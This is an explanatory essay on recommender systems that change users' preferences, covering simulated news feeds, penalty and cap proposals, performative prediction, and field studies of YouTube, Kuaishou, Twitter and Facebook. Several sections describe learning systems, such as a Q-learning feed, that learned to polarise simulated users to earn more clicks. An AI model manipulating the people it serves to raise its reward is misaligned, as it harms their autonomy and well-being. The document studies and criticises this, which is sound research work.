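Suppose a video app can show one of two clips. Clip A holds a viewer for 4 minutes every time. Clip B holds them for only 3 minutes the first time, but it forms a habit, and after that it holds them for 6. With discount factor γ, the totals are:

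A: 4/(1 − γ)

B: 3 + 6γ/(1 − γ)

If only the present counts, A has the higher total, 4 to 3. At γ = 0.9, B has the higher total, 57 to 40. The totals are equal at γ = 1/3, and B's is higher at any γ above that. The habit can form without anyone intending it, because the engineers asked for minutes and changing the viewer's taste produces more of them. The totals would be the same if B were a language lesson that gets more enjoyable with practice.

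*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines *user tampering* as influencing people's opinions or preferences to earn more reward later. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. The app with γ = 0.9 meets this definition, because without the habit it would show clip A. An app that taught people Spanish would also meet it, since the definition applies whether or not the change is good for them.

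Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the opportunity exists in almost any recommender of this kind. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Clicks therefore depend on opinions that the system does not record. If recommendations can change those opinions, they can change later clicks, and training can lead the system to exploit this effect even though nobody programmed it to represent opinions. Deleting the click history would remove the opportunity, but it would also remove the data the system learns from.

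### Experiments on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news feed to test whether an ordinary algorithm would shift users' preferences to get more clicks. The system made 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others, and the "strong right" user was the mirror image. Two users were more moderate and one was a centrist. Drawing on research that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, the simulation raised users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%, whenever the feed showed them the other side.

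Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one would. If ten of them were enough to reach the 75% limit, the system would lose 3 clicks, and every left-wing article after that would bring in an extra 0.35. The system would be ahead after nine more recommendations.

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few of them earned clicks. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to the user, who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it repeated the pattern with new users who were not in the training data. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it followed the user's existing tastes.

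A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with whichever source had done best, received about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training repeatedly produced tampering policies when a safer policy of similar value existed. The result also suggests that, at least in this simulation, an operator could have avoided tampering and lost little reward.

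In the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built, an outer loop of selection made readers' interests drift faster, but the audience could also change because some readers left. Putting a topic at the top of the page always raised a reader's interest in it. But readers who disliked the top article also became less likely to return, so the service could improve its predictions by losing the readers who were hard to predict. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. An audience can therefore become more extreme without anyone in it changing their mind, which makes it hard to tell from a platform's averages whether individual readers have changed. Selection increased drift only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. In less accurate ones, drift was lower with selection than with ordinary training.

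Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, studied the problem in companionship rather than news. In their simulation, a user's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a store of harm. Agents trained on engagement learned to give immediate relief but did not reduce the underlying loneliness. The authors compared them with agents trained on long-term well-being and concluded that designers should reward well-being or try to infer the right reward. The result follows fairly directly from the simulation's assumptions that repeated comfort is harmful and that the engagement reward omits this harm. The simulation makes the worry precise, but it provides no evidence that real companionship apps have this effect.

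### Estimating a shift in advance

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to forecast how a new recommender will change people before an operator releases it, using records that platforms already hold. They trained a model on past menus of content and what users chose from them. The model infers what a user currently wants, predicts the next choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats. Running the model with a different recommender forecasts how the same users would change.

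They tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Everyone started near the same point. Users in two regions of the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender could therefore gain by moving people there. A long-horizon system trained by reinforcement learning drove most users into one region. A short-horizon system, which considered only immediate engagement, pushed them the same way but less strongly.

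Carroll and colleagues then trained versions with a penalty. These still earned reward for engagement, but also for choosing content that would have suited the user's initial tastes, and content that would have suited the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. The table gives the scores when the researchers used the simulation's true rules instead of the forecasting model (totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding).

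| System | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by showing people things that had no value to them, judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The large improvement in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised systems were trained to raise that same sum.

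The forecasting model ranked the long-horizon systems correctly but overestimated the score of the bad one. When the team trained an unpenalised system on forecast users, the model estimated its summed score at 7.17, while the true score was 3.36, so an operator relying on such forecasts would have underestimated how bad the system was.

The users in these four studies are all simulated. In each study, the researchers wrote a rule for how content changes users, then tested whether a learning system would exploit it. The studies show that standard methods can find and exploit such a rule when doing so increases their reward. They don't show whether real people change in these ways, how much they change, or whether a commercial recommender could detect a slow change in taste among everything else that affects viewing. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose conditions in which the system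 would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that trying to produce tampering in real users would raise ethical problems. Outsiders can't easily look for it on existing platforms either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost all the popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, partly to stop people gaming them. The field evidence from real feeds answers only some of these questions.

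### Shortening the horizon

In the clip example, the app chooses clip A for any γ below 1/3. Shortening the horizon in this way helps less than the formula suggests, because an app that gives no weight to future rewards can still form the habit by accident.

Suppose the app keeps one score per clip and, after each showing, moves it halfway towards the minutes watched. A's score settles at 4. The app occasionally shows B at random to explore. The first showing brings in 3 minutes and lifts B's score from 0 to 1.5. By now the viewer has the habit, so the next two showings bring in 6 minutes each and raise the score to 3.75 and then 4.88. The app now favours B because its score is higher than A's. This happened even though the app gave no weight to the future. Its state did not record whether the viewer had the habit, so it credited the clip with minutes that the habit had produced.

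A similar effect explains why some of the agents tested by Krueger and colleagues acted as if future rewards mattered, even with the discount factor γ set to 0, which gives those rewards no weight. In a game against its own past choices, an agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained one point in the next round. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds when it was also receiving the reward for having cooperated in the round before. As a result, it came to value cooperating and defecting about equally.

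The same team tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates several learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner gives something up to change its environment, another gets the benefit. This brought the unwanted behaviour almost back to normal levels in both of the team's small tests, but it did not work well in the simulated news service, the test that most resembles a real feed.

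A short horizon also rules out recommendations that people would welcome but whose benefits take time to appear, such as the language lesson. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which several recommenders jointly decide what to show. Those that represent other interests, such as those of content creators or society, would plan ahead, while the one that represents the user's engagement would not.

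### Penalties and caps

Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from rewarding it for keeping their preferences as they are. Removing the incentive still lets people change for other reasons, such as hearing a good argument, whereas the reward gives the system an incentive to prevent even that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system optimised only for people's initial tastes would try to keep those tastes from changing, which is one reason they added the random-feed measure and kept engagement in the reward.

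A penalty also has a price that the system can pay. If a preference shift brings in enough extra engagement, the total reward still rises. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose fixed limits instead, under the name *bounded influence*. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and call the distance between the two at time t Δ(t). The system must satisfy two conditions:

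Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here δ limits each step and B limits the total over the whole period. The system may not exceed either limit, however much engagement it would gain.

Suppose a viewer's interest in gambling videos would stay at 10 out of 100 under the baseline, but a new feed raises it to 14 in the first week and it stays there. A cap of 5 allows this weekly gap of 4, but a budget of 20 is used up after five weeks, even though the viewer's interest hasn't changed since the first. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast people change. As written, it limits the size of the gap, all of which can open in a single week. Limiting speed would need a cap on how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

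Averaging expected preferences over all users could hide much of the change in individuals' preferences. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the feed pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, which could leave the average unchanged. The limits would have to apply to each person separately, and the operator would have to infer each person's preferences from behaviour. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch, without experiments, and leave others to choose the distance measure, both limits and the baseline.

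### The baseline problem

Penalties and caps both depend on measuring how much a system has changed someone, so both need a *baseline*, an account of how that person would otherwise have changed. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, because the same person can't spend the same year both with and without the system.

A person's interest in politics might be 20 out of 100 at the start of an election year. With no app, conversations with friends would have raised it to 35. With an app that picked items at random, it would have reached 25. With the real feed, it reaches 40. The feed has therefore shifted their interest by 20 points from the starting point, 15 relative to the random feed, and 5 relative to having no app. A different feed that kept their interest at 20 would get a perfect score on the first measure, even though it would have held their interest 15 points below the level it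 would have reached with no app.

Better data could make each of those figures more accurate, but choosing between them is a value judgement about which influences a person should be exposed to. Choosing the starting point means treating the person's present wants as the ones to protect, while choosing life without the app means accepting the influence of friends, advertisers and newspapers as background and treating the app's influence as interference.

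Carroll and colleagues use the random feed because it removes the recommender's control over what people see, and they call the resulting changes "natural". They admit that these changes stand in for how people would develop if they could see all the content and choose freely, which they could not measure. But a random feed is not neutral, because its effect depends on what is in the library. If the library is full of gambling videos, a random feed will show many of them. In their own simulation, the random feed also made tastes drift, towards the region opposite the one the trained systems favoured. People also tend to follow recommendations closely even when these are random, according to research cited in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025).

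*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticises this baseline. It argues that some people welcome the way a recommender changes their preferences, and that one can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by knowing people's *meta-preferences*. These are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy jazz or wishing one did not enjoy gambling. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) likewise distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and call for a field of research on how AI systems change preferences.

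Asking people what they want to want is probably the best available improvement, because it lets the jazz listener and the reluctant gambler have different baselines, but it still requires a value judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers a platform that asks users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and takes their answers into account. The platform may have a direct interest in ignoring those answers, and it may be wrong to serve some meta-preferences. If people have used the platform for years, it may also have partly shaped their answers.

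Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor, who is supposed to change what pupils care about. They also point out that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when people are already on a harmful course, as with addiction. A system that helped someone stop gambling would be measured as having a large influence.

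*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight natural definitions of success for systems that can change what people want. All of them could either permit undesirable influence or prove too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious definitions, as Kanwal and Tran describe it, requires a system to be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences a person could come to hold. This avoids having to choose between those sets of preferences, but very often little other than inaction meets the requirement.

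An operator can still compare a shift against several baselines at once and investigate if it looks large against all of them. Carroll and colleagues had a similar idea when they added their measures together, but giving the measures equal weight was also a judgement. Whether such a shift is wrong depends on how far it is acceptable to steer people, which is disputed.

### When people respond to a model

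People also change their behaviour without changing what they want. The general theory of this is performative prediction, which studies how using a model changes the data it is later applied to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the theory with the example of a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

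In the theory, a model is *stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues use a formal example about a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. The example can be restated, with invented numbers, as a bank scoring two groups of applicants.

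Suppose that if the bank gave everyone a neutral score of 50%, 70% of applicants with a good record would repay, as would 30% of those with a poor record. Better scores bring better terms, so a group's repayment rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points the bank adds to its score, and falls by 2 for every 10 it takes away. The bank measures error as the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

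| Scoring | Good record: score | Good record: repay | Poor record: score | Poor record: repay | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

If the bank starts with neutral scores and keeps retraining, its score for the good group is 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. At that point the predictions are exactly right and retraining changes nothing. An analyst who compared scores with outcomes would find no fault in the model, even though the model helped cause some of the defaults it predicts.

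The optimal model has a lower error even though its scores are wrong for both groups. Its scores exaggerate the difference between the groups, which makes applicants with a good record more likely to repay and those with a poor record more likely to default. This lowers the error because people who nearly always do the same thing are easier to predict. The model is optimal only in terms of the bank's prediction error. For applicants with a poor record, the neutral scores were the best of the three.

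Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and people do not react too strongly to small changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) warns that a stable model may be a poor substitute for the optimal one when the strength of people's reaction cannot be known in advance. Even so, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes stability as one of the main aims of this research.

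The basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the operator deploys it, which rules out habits. Clip B holds a new viewer for 3 minutes and a habitual viewer for 6, so the data depend on the viewer's history as well as on the current model. The theory therefore fits less well for people whom a system has gradually changed than for people who respond only to its current rules.

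### Behaving for the algorithm

People who know that a model is used to assess them may change their behaviour to get a better result. Researchers call the problem of designing models that account for this *strategic classification*, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. Credit is the standard example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes customers who alter the financial details that a bank's model uses, until the model stops working.

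In a music experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants believed that the researchers were learning their tastes, and half also expected personalised recommendations at the end. That half behaved differently from the rest on almost all the measures. Participants also changed their behaviour according to what they had been told about how the algorithm learned. The experimenters infer that people were trying to improve the recommendations they would later receive.

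When people act strategically, it is harder to infer what they want from their behaviour. A listener may skip a song they love because they don't want ten more like it. If the system treats the skip as a sign of dislike, it learns something false, but the listener may get a better feed as a result. Acting strategically is sometimes the only way people can correct a system that measures the wrong thing.

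People can also mislead a learning system to get money. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a public authority that pays people to travel in less polluting ways and adjusts the payment to the person. In the paper's simulation, calibrated on records of trips in London, the authority pays £0.90 per bike trip to travellers who lean towards driving, £0.10 to those who lean towards public transport, and nothing to those who lean towards cycling. Keen cyclists get nothing because they would cycle anyway, which gives them a reason to pass themselves off as drivers.

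Earlier researchers generally assumed that the authority accepts whatever type of traveller a person claims to be. Under that assumption, a keen cyclist can claim to be a driver, keep cycling, and collect £0.90 a trip. Araldo and colleagues instead have the authority infer each person's type from their past trips, so the cyclist has to travel like a driver to be classified as one.

Suppose the cyclist would normally cycle nine trips in ten, and values each of those trips £1 more than going by car. If the authority immediately believes the cyclist's claim to be a driver, the cyclist earns £8.10 over ten trips by lying and gives up no rides. If the authority judges by behaviour, and a driver would cycle only two trips in ten, the cyclist earns at most £1.80 by pretending and gives up seven rides, worth £7 in total. In the full simulation, pretending also left people better off when the authority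 believed what they said, and worse off when it learned from their choices.

Araldo and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain from pretending, and it has a surprising consequence. The harder it is for the authority to tell the types apart, the less anyone can gain by imitating another type, because the imitation has little effect on what the authority pays. An authority that is slow to classify people personalises its payments less accurately, but is also harder to exploit. The proof guarantees that pretending does not pay in any round t for which

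t < 1 + (2/I) × (C/R)²

I is the most that a single choice can reveal about which type a person is, measured as a KL divergence. C is the least a person loses by pretending in a round, and R is the difference in benefit between the highest and lowest payments. If C is half of R and I is 0.02, the guarantee covers the first 25 rounds. If I is 0.08, which means the types are easier to tell apart, the guarantee covers only the first seven. After that, pretending may or may not benefit the person.

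These travellers are also simulated, and the model restricts how they can cheat. Each person must choose one type to imitate and keep to it on every trip. The model therefore leaves out the cyclist who drives for a month to qualify for the payment and then goes back to cycling to collect it. People do sometimes make sacrifices to qualify for money. Araldo and colleagues cite research that found some people had cut their working hours to receive a subsidy for the under-employed.

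## Video and social media feeds

In simulations, a recommender can learn to shift people's preferences if the researchers write a rule under which doing so increases its reward. It is harder to find out what happens in real feeds. A few companies have described feeds that use reinforcement learning and reported the results of live tests, but they mostly measured how much people used the feeds. Outside researchers have studied effects on people's feelings and opinions, usually with far smaller samples.

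### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning system that Google ran on YouTube. It was one of many programs that each selected a short list of candidate videos. A separate model then scored all the candidates and chose what the viewer saw. The 2022 Berkeley white paper's description of YouTube as relying on supervised learning was therefore roughly right, but reinforcement learning already influenced which videos reached the final ranking.

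The state is a list of numbers that summarises the viewer's history, and a neural network updates it as new events come in. The action is to nominate a video from a catalogue of millions. The reward reflects what the viewer does, and a recommended video that the viewer doesn't click gets a reward of zero. The system adds up rewards over only the next 4 to 10 hours.

A program that learns chess can play millions of games against itself. YouTube's system had to learn from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, which overrepresent whatever those recommenders favoured. Suppose they showed clip A 90 times and clip B 10 times, and each showing brought in 4 minutes for A and 6 for B. A learner that just adds up the minutes credits A with 360 and B with 60, and ends up recommending A 86% of the time. The engineers corrected for this by weighting each logged showing by

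π(a|s) / β(a|s)

Here π is the chance that the new policy picks video a in state s, and β is the chance that the old recommenders picked it. Dividing by β makes each showing of B count nine times as much as a showing of A. B's 60 minutes then count as 540 against A's 360, and the learner comes to favour B.

The engineers had no record of β for all the other recommenders, so they trained a network to estimate it. They also capped the weights at about 20. Without a cap, one chance viewing could give a huge weight to a video that the old system almost never showed. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%.

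Viewers see several recommendations at once, but the standard method puts nearly all its probability on the single best video. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's chance of being picked on each draw and K is the number of draws, 16 in the live system. When π is 1%, the multiplier is about 14, so training quickly raises the chance of a promising video. When π is 30%, the multiplier is about 0.08. A video with that chance is almost certain to appear among 16 draws, so training concentrates on other videos.

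The team tested these changes one after another on live users, each against the version before it.

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some exploratory recommendations | +0.07% | not given |
| Correcting for the logged data | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting for several recommendations at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.85% is about 31 seconds. Chen and colleagues describe the goal as users' long-term satisfaction, but they measured use, which doesn't show whether viewers were glad to have watched. When people watched more videos in the same time, the team took it as a sign of more enjoyment. They also counted it as an improvement when people spent more time on slightly fewer videos.

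The 0.85% also doesn't show that the system had learned to change people. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the paper never isolates the effect of planning ahead. The paper doesn't compare discount factors, and recommendations in its simulations don't affect the user's state. Its correction for logged data also ignores how often the new policy would lead viewers into each state. The tests show that the system selected videos better. Planning 4 to 10 hours ahead would leave little room to plan a change in someone's tastes over months, although a system can still reinforce a habit it has accidentally created in a viewer.

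### Rewarding people for coming back

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has used a longer-term reward. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes training the app's feed to shorten the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again.

Eight supervised models first predict how a user will respond to each candidate video, for example by watching for a long time, liking it or commenting. The reinforcement learning system's action is to choose a weight between 0 and 4 for each model's predictions. These weights determine how much a predicted like counts relative to a predicted comment for that user at that moment. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals.

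The reward arrives only when the user returns, often hours later. Training minimises the sum of the gaps between visits. Each gap is weighted 5% less than the one before, so the tenth counts 63% as much as the first. Because people's routines also affect when they return, the engineers divided each actual gap by a predicted one and trained separate policies for heavy and light users. They also kept an immediate reward made up of seconds watched plus likes, follows, comments and shares.

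In a live test against a standard method for tuning such weights, the gains levelled off after about 100 days. People opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. These changes are small, but Cai and colleagues say a 0.1% gain in daily users is statistically significant on platforms of this size.

The team also tested the value of planning ahead, though only in a simulator built from logged behaviour. Users came back after 2.00 days on average when the system considered only the next return, and after 1.96 days when it also counted later returns, with a discount factor of 0.9. This addresses the question that the YouTube paper left open, but the difference is only 2%.

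Reinforcement learning can also affect how often an app interrupts people. Rawat describes how Facebook used it to decide whether to send or drop certain notifications. The reward combined measures of activity and interaction with a penalty for each notification sent. The supervised system it replaced could not credit a notification with activity that came much later. The new policy raised activity without sending many more notifications, because a separate controller kept the sending rate close to the old one.

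Some newer recommenders use reinforcement learning without aiming at long-term reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives two deployed examples, OneRec and OxygenREC, which are trained to make recommendations that agree with the scores of an existing ranking model. The paper's own music recommender instead optimises over a whole listening session, in which a like earns 1 point and a track played to the end earns 0.1. This recommender beat methods that predict the next track, but only in estimates made from logged data, not in a live test.

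Other large feeds mainly predict engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. According to reporting from December 2021, TikTok's algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. These feeds are not clearly reinforcement learning systems, but ranking posts by such predictions still optimises engagement, so the experiments on Twitter and Facebook below are relevant.

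### Why people use what they don't value

A company that ranks its feed by engagement infers what people want from what they do, an approach economists call revealed preference. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have built a model in which this inference fails. In their model, a person has two sets of preferences, one impulsive (System 1) and one considered (System 2). Someone may open an app for a good reason, guided by System 2, but System 1 can then keep them scrolling.

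In a simplified example with invented numbers, someone opens an app to read messages from friends, which is worth 10 points to them. The app then plays clips. Each minute of clips subtracts 1 point, because on reflection they would rather be doing something else. At the end of each minute, they keep watching on impulse with probability p, so they watch for 1/(1 − p) minutes on average.

| Chance of watching another minute (p) | Average minutes | Value of the visit |
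|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −10 |

As the clips get harder to put down, the company sees viewing rise from 2 minutes towards 10, while each visit becomes less valuable to the person. Past 10 minutes, opening the app does them more harm than good. If they notice this, they delete the app, and viewing drops to zero. The full model can produce the same pattern, with engagement rising steadily until users suddenly quit.

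Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan assume a platform that wants only to benefit its users, but it still goes wrong because it can observe only engagement. The problem is therefore the gap between engagement and benefit to users, and changing the business model would not be enough to fix it. Longer visits aren't always worse for users. If each minute of clips added 1 point instead of subtracting 1, the 20-minute visit would be the best in the table, but the record of minutes watched would be the same.

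The model gives some reason to prefer return visits to minutes, since people have more chance to reflect before they open an app than halfway through a clip. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that relies on this idea, and Cai and colleagues also treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. But people also open apps out of habit. Kuaishou's reward favours shorter gaps between visits, whether someone returns because yesterday's videos were good or because they check the app at every red light.

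### What ranking does to people

To find out whether people value what an engagement-based feed selects, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

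The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average tweet it chose was angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The political tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose.

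The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both the recent tweets and the algorithm's selection will be angry, and only the difference between them can come from the ranking. Readers reported more happiness with the algorithm's selection, as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety, so the feed was more emotional in general, not just more unpleasant. The ratings record how people felt just after reading a tweet in a survey, not whether months of such tweets change their opinions.

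*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed what people saw on X (formerly Twitter). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed a ten-day study using a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down the feed for some people and adding more of them for others.

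The researchers asked how warmly people felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. With fewer flagged posts, warmth was 2.11 degrees higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). With more, it was 2.48 degrees lower (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both intervals reach almost to zero, however, and nobody knows whether shifts seen over one week would last or build up. In surveys within the feed, people shown fewer flagged posts were about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those shown more were about 5 points angrier. The emotions people reported for the whole week did not differ significantly.

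Earlier and much larger experiments had found little change in attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram for three months. Some users kept the algorithmic feed, and the rest got a chronological one. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and feelings about the other party did not measurably differ from those of the algorithmic group. A companion experiment on Facebook cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no effect on attitudes.

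In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

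These results can be reconciled because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others. On Facebook in 2020, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, so the effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they most expected to affect how people felt about opponents, and then measured those feelings.

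The 2026 study suggests another explanation for the null results. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Switching off a feed that someone has used for years therefore doesn't show what they would be like if they had never used it, which is the baseline problem in a real feed. The Meta experiments switched the algorithm off for existing users, so they could have missed influence it had already had. They could equally have found nothing because there was little influence to find, and an experiment that only switches the algorithm off can't distinguish between these explanations.

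The evidence suggests that ranking can change what people feel while they scroll and can shift some attitudes slightly over a few weeks. No experiment described here shows a feed learning, as the simulated news feed did, to change someone's politics because this would increase later engagement.

### How creators adapt to ranking

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while everyone else kept posting as before. They therefore don't measure any effect that feeds have by changing what people post.

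In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that led people to talk to one another, especially friends and family. It said the change was for users' well-being, and in effect it replaced one proxy, time spent passively, with another, a score for interactions. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the score initially gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment.

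Under those weights, a publisher's article that gets 100 likes and 2 long comments scores 160, while one that starts an argument and gets 30 likes and 20 long comments scores 630. The formula counts comments the same way whether they come from a friendly conversation or a quarrel between strangers.

Publishers and political parties noticed the effects of Facebook's new algorithm. The chief executive of BuzzFeed wrote to Facebook that the most divisive material was going viral and that this encouraged publishers to make more of it. Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in Europe had changed how they communicated. One Polish party estimated that the algorithm had caused the share of its posts that were negative to rise from 50% to 80%.

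This is the exogenous feedback that the Berkeley white paper warned about, and an example of Goodhart's law. Comments may have been a decent sign of worthwhile conversation until publishers started writing posts to attract them. The evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial, since it comes from complaints and from parties' estimates of their own behaviour, and politics in several countries was becoming more hostile anyway. But a trial that changed individual feeds could not have detected the effect, because users with a chronological feed would still have seen the Polish party's angrier posts.

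### Compulsive use

Most people who worry about feeds are more concerned about being unable to stop than about politics. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a report by the European Commission's scientific service, covers the business model that encourages companies to maximise engagement, the design features they use, the psychology behind those features, and the problematic use and risks to well-being that might follow. It also covers where researchers disagree. Each step from the business model to the effects on well-being needs separate evidence, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

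YouTube and Kuaishou tested changes to their recommenders on live users and counted a change as a success when people watched more or came back sooner. In randomised tests at Twitter, the engagement-based feed kept people on the platform longer than a chronological one.

There is also good evidence that some of this use is unwanted. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users, some of whom were paid to use social media less for a few weeks. They still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the earlier use was partly habit. Participants who could set binding limits on their future use did so and used their phones less. The paper estimates that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The study treats each app as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of that 31% is due to ranking rather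 than notifications, friends or boredom.

The link to illness is much less certain. Wiesboeck and Wang (2026) cite a World Health Organization report covering Europe, in which the share of adolescents reporting problematic social media use rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (The Irish Times, 2026) also reports researchers' view that the wider problem is common and growing. But surveys can't show what caused the increase, and a pandemic kept many teenagers at home with their phones between 2018 and 2022. Some may also use social media heavily because they are already unhappy.

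The strongest denial comes from the technology think tank ITIF (2026), which objects to proposed European rules on "addictive design". It points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and argues that no clinical evidence shows such design features cause addiction. It also argues that if anything leading to "excessive" use is addictive, the label could cover books and television.

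ITIF is right that heavy use is not the same as addiction, and that a definition based on excess needs some standard for how much is too much. But its argument doesn't show that the features are harmless. People can spend more time on feeds than they want to without having a disorder, and the study of self-control measured this using the limits people said they would set for themselves. The comparison with books also leaves out the feedback loop, since a feed selects what to show each person based on what held their attention before, while a book's text is fixed.

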